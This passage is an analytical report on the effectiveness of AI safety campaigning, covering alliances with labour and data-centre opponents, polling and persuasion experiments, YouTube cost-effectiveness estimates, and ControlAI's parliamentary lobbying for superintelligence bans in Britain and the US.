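Some campaigners on present harms would not want the alliance because they see talk of extinction as a distraction from people whom AI already hurts. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published in October 2026, opens with Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. The article is sympathetic to her, but it soon moves on, with the words "Forget killer robots", to lost jobs, copied art and the poorly paid workers who help to train AI. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion who helped start Pull The Plug, thinks that both sides make good points and need each other.

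Some potential allies also distrust the people involved in AI safety, which is closely tied to effective altruism (EA). Transformer reported that a former Biden official had told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". One unnamed official's remark is weak evidence about a whole political camp, but a union organiser who has read about the movement's donors could reasonably want to know who funds a group before allying with it.

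The AI Resist List, a public database that went online on 20 May 2026, shows how much opposition to AI has developed separately from the safety groups. The Distributed AI Research Institute and other organisations supported it, including the Refugee Law Lab of Petra Molnar, who describes the project in *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (2026). Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from what she calls the Global Majority, countries outside the rich West. The list's makers contacted every initiative they named and, with one exception, included only those that consented.

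Many of the listed campaigns are about work. In Nairobi, nearly 900 people belong to an association of data labellers, who prepare the examples AI systems learn from. A Japanese union tried to force IBM to disclose the AI data used to help set wages, and won a favourable settlement. In Quilicura, a working-class district near Santiago, Chile, residents posed as a chatbot for 12 hours and answered 25,000 prompts to make users think about the burden AI puts on places like theirs.

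The list is based on the idea that companies present AI's advance as inevitable in order to close off debate. To people who believe this, a warning that superintelligence is a few years away can sound much like the industry's advertising, especially when it quotes AI executives, as Irreplaceable's appeal does. Yet the campaigns for a pause also deny that AI is inevitable, and some of the July marchers in San Francisco carried signs saying so. An AI safety group would probably find it easier to win over the data labellers by supporting their demand for transparent contracts than by inviting them to a march about extinction.

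### What data centres show

On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted directly on data centres. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that they backed new restrictions or rejected projects in 44 of the 45 votes with complete counts. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts only 41 measures, 40 of which went the same way. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, though its result was hardly a vote for a data centre. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, voters there rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

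Many of the measures were milder than a ban, and several apply only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. But in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, about three-quarters of voters chose an outright ban. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so the votes took place disproportionately where opponents were already organised. Even so, a national survey from August, cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), found that 75% of the public opposed data centres in their own communities.

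No AI safety protest has drawn nearly this much support. The support also crosses party lines, since most Republicans oppose new data centres near them too. These voters look like ideal allies for a group that wants many supporters without polarising the public.

However, their reasons mostly differ from those of the safety groups. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, heard about utility bills and data centres almost every time. Capital B describes the votes as part of a longer struggle over pollution in Black neighbourhoods, with roots in the campaign against Musk's xAI site in Memphis. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people named other issues such as the cost of living. The question combined AI with data centres, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were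 thinking about AI escaping human control.

Restrictions on data centres could in principle make a catastrophe less likely, because companies make models more capable partly by training them with more computing power. The Center for AI Safety doubts that the restrictions will have this effect. Developers can build data centres in another state, or abroad if the whole country bans them. They can also improve their algorithms to get more out of the computers they have. AI may become dangerous before a shortage of data centres holds it back.

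The figures so far support the Center's doubts. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. The delayed projects equal about 6% of that. OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a 25-megawatt limit. The November measures are new and may slow later projects more, since moving a site takes time. But National Law Review expects them to make existing and fully approved data centres more valuable, which would benefit companies that already have many data centres.

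The votes may matter more for their effect on politicians. Voters angry about data centres removed the mayor and two council members in Piqua, Ohio, and the mayor in Yukon, Oklahoma. The Center for AI Safety notes that politicians have changed their positions on the subject quickly as opinion moved. In March Senator Bernie Sanders had already tried to use this anger to push for safety laws, proposing a nationwide halt to data centre construction until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers.

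Sanders's condition would make such an alliance useful to people worried about catastrophe. President Trump instead offered voters a pledge by technology companies to pay for their own power. The pledge came too late to help him in November, but a more generous deal on electricity bills might satisfy many of the same voters without making any model safer. A PauseAI chapter that joins a campaign against a local data centre can expect to meet new people and perhaps get a hearing from the council, but the campaign probably won't delay the next model unless it also asks for limits on frontier AI.

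## Do talks, videos and conversations change minds?

Volunteers who hand out leaflets about AI will meet few people who want it to develop faster. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed in late September said AI was developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put these figures at 63% and 2% in February, and YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) put them at 71% and 2% in May. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cited 67% and 2% in November.

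The pollsters worded their questions differently, and 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, so small differences between these figures mean little. AP-NORC ran its survey after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, but about as many people thought AI was moving too fast as in February. Most people who are open to that view may already hold it.

Democrats and Republicans may be starting to differ on the pace of AI. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown could have widened the gap, though some of the difference may come from the change of pollster. The two polls also had different results on age. YouGov found that people under 45 were more likely than older people to call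 the pace about right, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports more concern among AP-NORC's respondents under 30 than among those over 60.

Safety rules are popular too. Wiblin said four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important aim for the government. But respondents could rate several AI policy aims that highly, and almost as many did so for protecting workers. They didn't have to weigh AI against rent or health care.

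AI came 22nd of 39 issues in David Shor's polling, which is a better guide to how much the issue matters to voters than Wiblin's estimate. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the voters' backlash in November, but that is his own judgement, and anger about data centres could account for a good part of AI's role.

The gap between belief and worry existed by 2023. In a survey that year by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, quoted in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but 72% worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving lorries. He also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*, and said, "I really don't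 have anything I can do to control it." Something practical to do would probably help him more than another argument about extinction.

In one series of surveys, the share of Americans who name AI as a likely cause of human extinction has risen a lot. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about existential risks, asks people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. About 7% of Americans named AI in its early surveys, and the share later reached 24%, according to its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory recruits people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in studies, and they may follow technology more closely than most. The news probably caused much of the rise, so campaigns need better evidence to claim credit for it.

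### Asking people before and after

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised objections, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

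Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. Answers changed most among the 15 people who said they had known only a little about the subject. Nine of them gave a higher answer and none gave a lower one, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer, and two gave a lower one.

The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

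Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the rise the event caused. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give a higher number partly to please him, even anonymously. Forty people completed only the first survey, and they may have been the least impressed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems. They also identified newcomers by asking about earlier knowledge only after the event, so some people whose views had just changed may have decided that they hadn't known much before. Giving the same two surveys to a similar audience before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change anyway. No one surveyed the audience again a month later.

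Wilson had 100 Americans read one of four short texts about AI risk. On average they spent three minutes on the text and the questions. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophe and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that views on AI risk are easy to influence. But he didn't measure concern before the reading, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and relatives. His scale also had one answer for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern, so someone answering at random would report more concern 60% of the time.

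A story in which people gradually lose control of AI did best, scoring 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3. An explanation of how AI can pursue goals too literally scored 1.24. With only 25 readers for each text, chance could account for the difference. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit the 80 strangers in his sample, or about $1.57 each. For about the same amount again, he could have added a control group of 80 people who read something unrelated and answered the same questions.

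The Observatory ran earlier studies of this kind. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes the first, in which all participants answered questions before and after seeing material from the mass media. Awareness of the risk rose, especially among women and people with a bachelor's degree, but support for military involvement in AI development did not. A follow-up used more media items and also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

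In a comment on Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), the Observatory's founder later put its "average persistent conversion rate" at 22%, meaning the share of people who changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk. He estimated that the organisation had converted about 1.8 million people, which at that rate would take more than eight million readers or viewers. He based his audience estimate mostly on circulation figures and said it might be too high. The rate may also be too high, because people in a survey have agreed to look at an article that a newspaper's subscribers can skip.

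### What a comparison group adds

Two experiments on other subjects used a stricter test. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 1,900 people to three groups. The first group wrote a story, with help from an AI system, about how cuts in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives. The second read a ready-made story on the same issue. The third used the same AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. If the third group had changed as much as the first, the writing exercise would have caused the change, not the policy problem.

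The personal stories made both risks feel much closer. The average person in the first group felt closer to the risk than roughly four-fifths of the third group. On satellites, support for protective policies was also substantially higher than in the third group, by 0.67 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). On science funding, the difference was only 0.10 standard deviations, which could be chance. So people can come to feel that a danger concerns them personally without changing their minds about what the government should do.

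Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected opinions on satellites to shift more because the subject is less divisive. They also found the largest effects among people who knew little about the issue, much as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard. AI risk was once unfamiliar to most people and not tied to any political party. If the parties take sides and nearly everyone has heard the arguments, a talk that persuaded newcomers in 2026 may persuade fewer people later.

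*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about extinction will not build the public movement that AI policy needs. Shor's ranking offers some support, since people can accept the danger and still care more about other things. Applications to volunteer with PauseAI surged after Coxon's warning about extinction, which counts against a strong version of the claim, but those applicants were a tiny and unusual part of the public. A message can leave most people unmoved and still recruit the few who will organise, so a group needs to decide whether it wants to persuade the public or recruit organisers before it chooses its message.

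### How long a conversation lasts

Conversation seems to persuade better than a short written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with an AI model for about nine minutes on average. The conversations shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model did. When researchers asked some of the participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

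Human persuaders had less lasting success in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They moved opinions by 7.3 percentage points immediately after a typed conversation, but when researchers contacted participants again, the effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. In another part of the research, professional canvassers asked people for charitable donations by text. About four and a half months later, neither their conversations nor the AI's had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

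Two American political scientists, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, have studied doorstep conversations in field experiments. *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) tested conversations of about ten minutes with voters in Miami. Canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect that memory with the experience of transgender people. Other voters, chosen at random, had a conversation about recycling. Prejudice fell in the first group, and the difference between the groups remained three months later.

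Election campaigns have been far less persuasive. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that visits, calls, post and advertising had no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect, but it faded before people voted.

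A third paper, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), helps to explain when the effects of conversations last. In three experiments, 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In one of them, some canvassers only made arguments, while others also exchanged personal stories with the voter and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no effect, but the conversations with stories still had one at least four months later. That effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the population past about 3% of other people.

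This evidence is about prejudice and elections, so it is only an indirect guide to AI. But it casts doubt on the usual way of preparing volunteers, which is to teach them answers to objections. Wilson's friends and family repeatedly objected that earlier panics about technology had come to nothing, and that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn on anyone. He replied to the first objection that no law of nature guarantees humanity's survival, and that nuclear war was narrowly avoided partly because so many people worried about it. He replied to the second by explaining how a system can do damage by pursuing a goal literally. These answers seemed to work, but he was talking to people who knew him, and he didn't check whether the effect lasted.

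A volunteer who followed the canvassing research would first ask what the other person had seen AI do at work or at their children's school, then tell their own story of becoming worried. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests telling friends and colleagues how your own thinking has changed, and looking out for people who are already becoming worried. Joseph Miller's easy session outside Brixton station shows that strangers will stop to talk, but nobody knows what they thought a month later.

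The findings on election campaigning may also become more relevant. Voters usually know which party they prefer, so a stranger at the door has little effect on their choice. Few people yet choose their view on frontier AI by party, but if the partisan gap in the September poll is real and keeps growing, conversations about a pause could become as ineffective as conversations about candidates.

### What is a minute of video worth?

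A volunteer can talk to perhaps a few dozen people in an afternoon, while a video can reach a million. Abramovitch and Chen tried to work out which AI safety YouTube channels give donors the most for their money. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer minute. They estimated viewing time by multiplying a channel's views by the length of its videos and by the share of each video that people watched, which they assumed was 33% where creators supplied no data. They then multiplied the viewing time by three weights and divided by the cost, including the value of the creator's unpaid time.

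The first weight is for the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence or useful skills counts for more. The second is for how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average Robert Miles video. The third runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how far the evaluator agrees with the message. In Abramovitch and Chen's example, a donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause, would give a video calling for a pause a weight of 0.5. A PauseAI supporter might well give the lower weight to the careers video instead, and would get a different ranking from the same data.

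Miles's own channel shows how the calculation works:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer minutes | 31.6 million | Views × length × 33% |
| Cost | $1 million | About $100,000 a year for ten years |
| Minutes per dollar | 31.6 | Minutes divided by cost |
| Audience weight | 12 | Judgement |
| Message quality | 1 | His videos are the standard |
| Agreement with the message | 1 | Judgement |
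| Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar | About 379 | 31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 |

For comparison, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar.

Miles replied that the figures were badly wrong. He had received only about $300,000, and he counted 121 to 144 million viewer minutes, including his appearances on Computerphile, a popular channel that other people run. He concluded that the estimate understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, which would raise the result to about 4,700 to 5,600. But the estimate's $1 million cost was meant to include his unpaid time. Keeping that cost and changing only the minutes gives a result of roughly 1,400 to 1,700.

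The audience weight of 12 matters as much as any of these corrections. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. However, Abramovitch found nearly all of them at two social venues, and admitted that this skewed the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. The weight may be reasonable for a donor who wants to recruit researchers, but it is weak evidence of who could persuade people outside those circles, such as a teacher in Utah.

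Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI safety on TikTok, disputed the overall weight of 0.1 that Abramovitch had given them. By Trazzi's count, people had watched the clips for 4.15 million minutes at a cost of $26,000, or 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch's weight reduces that to 16. Trazzi's own weight of about 1 leaves it at about 160, within the range of 150 to 300 that Abramovitch and Chen gave for good channels. Trazzi had an obvious interest in the higher number, but no measurement shows which is right. 80,000 Hours was also unsure how to weight its own videos, and estimated that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

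Counting minutes also favours long videos. Michael Dickens, a commenter, suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less to a viewer than the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, while Miles had 7. Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone acts on a video of a minute or less.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposes counting the actions viewers take if the aim of a video is action. His best example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, which spent its whole length urging viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A far more polished video that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes it led to many fewer emails.

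Someone who emails a politician after a single video was probably already worried, and the video gave them something to do. Siliconversations' 2,000 emails are only an output, and their value depends on what the politicians did in response.

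## Does pressure on lawmakers change what they do?

Emails to politicians rarely lead directly to a public commitment. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, and the quarter or so who live in Britain have sent over 10,000 such emails. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, estimates that these emails alone persuaded five to ten of the parliamentarians who have signed ControlAI's statement on AI, or about one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the assessment. Those ties could have biased the estimate in ControlAI's favour, so a low figure is more credible than a high one would have been.

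The emails may have helped in ways this estimate misses, for instance by making a politician more willing to accept a meeting. A campaign usually hopes that messages will lead to meetings, meetings to public statements, and statements to a bill and eventually a law. Each step needs its own evidence:

| Step | What would show movement | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The politician replies on the substance or agrees to meet | Counts of emails sent |
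| Meeting | Politicians invited to a meeting change their position more than similar politicians who were not | Agreement from people who already agreed |
| Public statement | The politician repeats it when it is costly, for example against party leaders | Signatures on a text that matches party policy |
| Bill | Ministers or party leaders back it, or it gets time for debate | Introduction by one sympathetic member |
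| Law | Companies change what they do because of it | A law that only describes what they did already |

### Experiments on legislators

The best evidence on messages to lawmakers comes from American state politics. For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Bergan studied a campaign by two public health groups for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Bergan randomly chose which legislators supporters would email. The emails raised support for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points. *Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Bergan and Richard Cole, estimated that phone calls from constituents raised support for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan by about 12 points.

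These are large effects, but each of the 400 members of New Hampshire's lower house represents only about 3,400 people. A British MP represents about 30 times as many, and a member of the US House of Representatives more than 200 times as many, so they can overlook a few emails much more easily. British party leaders also tell MPs how to vote on most bills. In both experiments, constituents asked for a particular vote on a bill already before the legislature, whereas most emails about AI have no such vote to influence.

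Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's plan for a tax rebate, then sent the local results to randomly chosen legislators. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). An AI safety group could copy this by commissioning a poll in one constituency, though the result would need to surprise the politician.

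Later studies are less encouraging. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so, and they were no better at judging local opinion afterwards. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found no detectable effects in four field experiments in two state legislatures. The early successes may have depended on the particular bills involved, or chance may have exaggerated them, since a state legislature provides only a small sample. None of these experiments was about AI.

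Who asks for a meeting also affects who attends it. Kalla and David Broockman worked with a group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local people about a bill. When the group described the visitors as campaign donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend as when it described them only as constituents. PauseAI's volunteers usually have only their votes to offer, so they will probably meet junior staff at first.

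In PauseAI's case for mass messages, Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians judge mass letters by how many people wrote and how much they seem to care, and pay less attention to how well they write. They borrow this from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who also thought that a movement needed to look worthy and united. But a tool that lets someone send a message in a minute gets more people to write partly by requiring less commitment.

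Torchbearer's MicroCommit is a tool of this kind. It has 1,500 users, but its total of 140,000 messages is a joint figure with ControlAI and a poor guide to how active those users are. Many of the senders may be on ControlAI's much larger mailing list and may never have used MicroCommit. Torchbearer Community also counts 8,500 requests reviewed, or fewer than six per user. If these are requests that users looked at before deciding whether to act, a typical user has probably sent only a few messages.

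### How ControlAI won its signatures

ControlAI relies mainly on meetings. It began emailing British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff on the campaign. In the first half of 2025, the two volunteers who surveyed outreach groups reported that the group had met 70 parliamentarians, 31 of whom (44%) had agreed to oppose superintelligence publicly. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters and had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Ninety-three supporters sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

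The most recent counts are only slightly higher. Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced ControlAI's bill, wrote after the change of government in July 2026 that he had joined a coalition of over 125 lawmakers. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, claimed in an undated comment that more than 130 lawmakers were supporters (Miotti). Growth may have slowed after May, or Sobel may have repeated an old figure.

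About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, that would account for only about 78 signatures. The other signers either signed by email or had decided to sign before their meeting.

Neither this rate nor the earlier 44% measures how persuasive ControlAI's staff are, because politicians choose whether to meet them. In a hypothetical group of 100 politicians, 20 are privately worried about AI. Fifteen of those 20 accept a meeting, as do 15 of the other 80. If all the worried politicians who attend sign and nobody else does, the campaign has a 50% success rate without changing anyone's mind. It would also be wrong to expect half of the remaining 70 to sign, since only five of them are worried. Excluding politicians who already supported the cause publicly does not solve the problem, because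 others may have kept their worries private.

In a House of Lords speech on 8 January 2026, one member called on the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. That is close to what ControlAI wants. But the member also described a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book, *The Silicon Idol* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI may have helped the member to speak up, which is worth doing, but it did not create the concern.

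Miotti expects success to build on itself, because each new supporter makes the next politician readier to listen and staff improve their briefing every week. The conversion rate gives this some support. It did not fall between 2025 and 2026, though it might have if ControlAI had approached the most sympathetic politicians first. However, the rates for the two years may not measure the same thing, and AI was more prominent in the news by 2026.

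ControlAI could find out more with little extra work, since it already wants to reach every parliamentarian. It could list those it has not yet contacted and invite a random half this spring and the other half in the autumn. Before the second round, it would compare how many people in each half had spoken publicly about the risk, keeping those who refused or ignored the invitation in the count. Any clear difference would be the effect of the campaign.

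ControlAI's results suggest that its method can at least win meetings outside Britain. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The group also says its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Several witnesses were ControlAI staff or came from other organisations worried about extinction, so the hearings are better evidence of access than of independent agreement.

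### What the signatories agreed to

The short text that British parliamentarians sign notes that leading scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Signatories warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

The statement doesn't include a call for a ban. If the first 31 supporters signed the same words, the 2025 overview overstated their position by saying that they opposed the development of superintelligence. Signing is also a bigger commitment for some lawmakers than for others. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it promised, while a Conservative may be asking for more regulation than the party wants. The supporters listed on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page include Viscount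 Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, and Anneliese Dodds of Labour.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 in 16 months works out at 94 a year, but that includes the devolved legislatures. Counting only Westminster, the rate is about 70. This is still impressive for a subject that few politicians knew much about.

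Another comparison is less fair. lgonza says that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the 6.8% of local councillors who signed a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge in two months. The 8.9% implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the two Westminster houses alone. Only 93 of the supporters sit in those houses, which is 6.6% of that total and slightly less than the councillors' share.

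ControlAI has the support of perhaps 7% of the Commons, far less than Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign won for a climate law. From 2005, that campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion supporting such a law. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signing a motion is easy, and climate change was already a familiar issue, but the figures give an idea of how broad the support was for a campaign that did produce a law.

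### The "kill switch" and the British bill

ControlAI's supporters first tried to change a government bill. On 18 March 2026 Sobel proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, using text he had drafted with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, such as a threat to many lives or to essential services. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and their operators could challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

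Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru supported the amendment, but the government didn't. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a version in the Lords, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports. Ministers again rejected the idea. The amendment had a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill because the government wanted the rest of the legislation to pass.

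Sobel introduced the separate bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. ControlAI says on its page *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* also names ControlAI as the source of the bill.

The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering, bypassing or disabling the human authorities responsible for it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to building such a system. The bill's effects would depend largely on how ministers used that power, since ordinary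 AI requires many of the same inputs.

More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This was a bigger commitment than signing ControlAI's statement, because it meant asking for a particular law that the government opposed. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

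The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called it unlikely to get much further. The bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP, and the government controls most parliamentary time. Many such bills come up at the end of a Friday sitting, when a single MP can block one by shouting "object". By the end of November there was no sign that the bill had advanced.

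Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and ControlAI supporter, continued to raise the subject in the Commons. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* on 26 October that Lake would call that evening for binding rules and an international agreement. On 18 November, Davies (2026) announced another debate in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. PauseAI's British branch had already helped to organise a debate on AI safety in December 2025, in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. The branch sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. A speech written by campaigners is weaker evidence of an MP's views than one the MP wrote alone, though the MP must still be willing to deliver it.

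Backbenchers may be easier to win over than ministers because the AI industry concentrates on ministers. lgonza counted 530 documented ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Some of these meetings were surely routine, but the difference suggests that the government's main sources of advice could stay the same even with a hundred supportive backbenchers.

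### The Sanders–Casar bill

ControlAI's part in the American bill is harder to establish. The Turkish news site Mynet reports that ControlAI advised on it (*Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*), but that could mean anything from suggesting clauses to commenting on a finished draft. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders might well have acted without ControlAI. Casar reportedly came to the issue by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Sanders had already proposed a halt to data centre construction in March.

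Sanders introduced the Senate version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the training of systems that use at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

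Both versions went to committees, and neither has become law. They will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Yassamin Ansari, one of the original supporters in the House, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

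A Democratic majority would make hearings more likely but wouldn't be enough to pass the bill. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto it. Not every Democrat supports a ban, either. A group that wants to show progress in 2027 could look for new sponsors outside the progressive wing, especially Republicans, or for a committee that votes on the bill after hearing evidence.

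### Letters, conferences and company promises

Lawmakers can also put pressure on companies without passing a law. In August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 63 British politicians. It accused the company of failing to honour safety commitments it had made publicly. While reporting on the letter, TIME established that Google DeepMind had not given the British AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

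PauseAI suggests that the letter was at least partly responsible. The order of events is consistent with that, and early testing was the kind of change the critics wanted. But the company may have already planned the testing, or may have been responding to the institute itself or to the bad publicity. An internal message or a statement from the institute could settle the question. It would also help to know whether other companies gave the institute more access over the same months without receiving such a letter.

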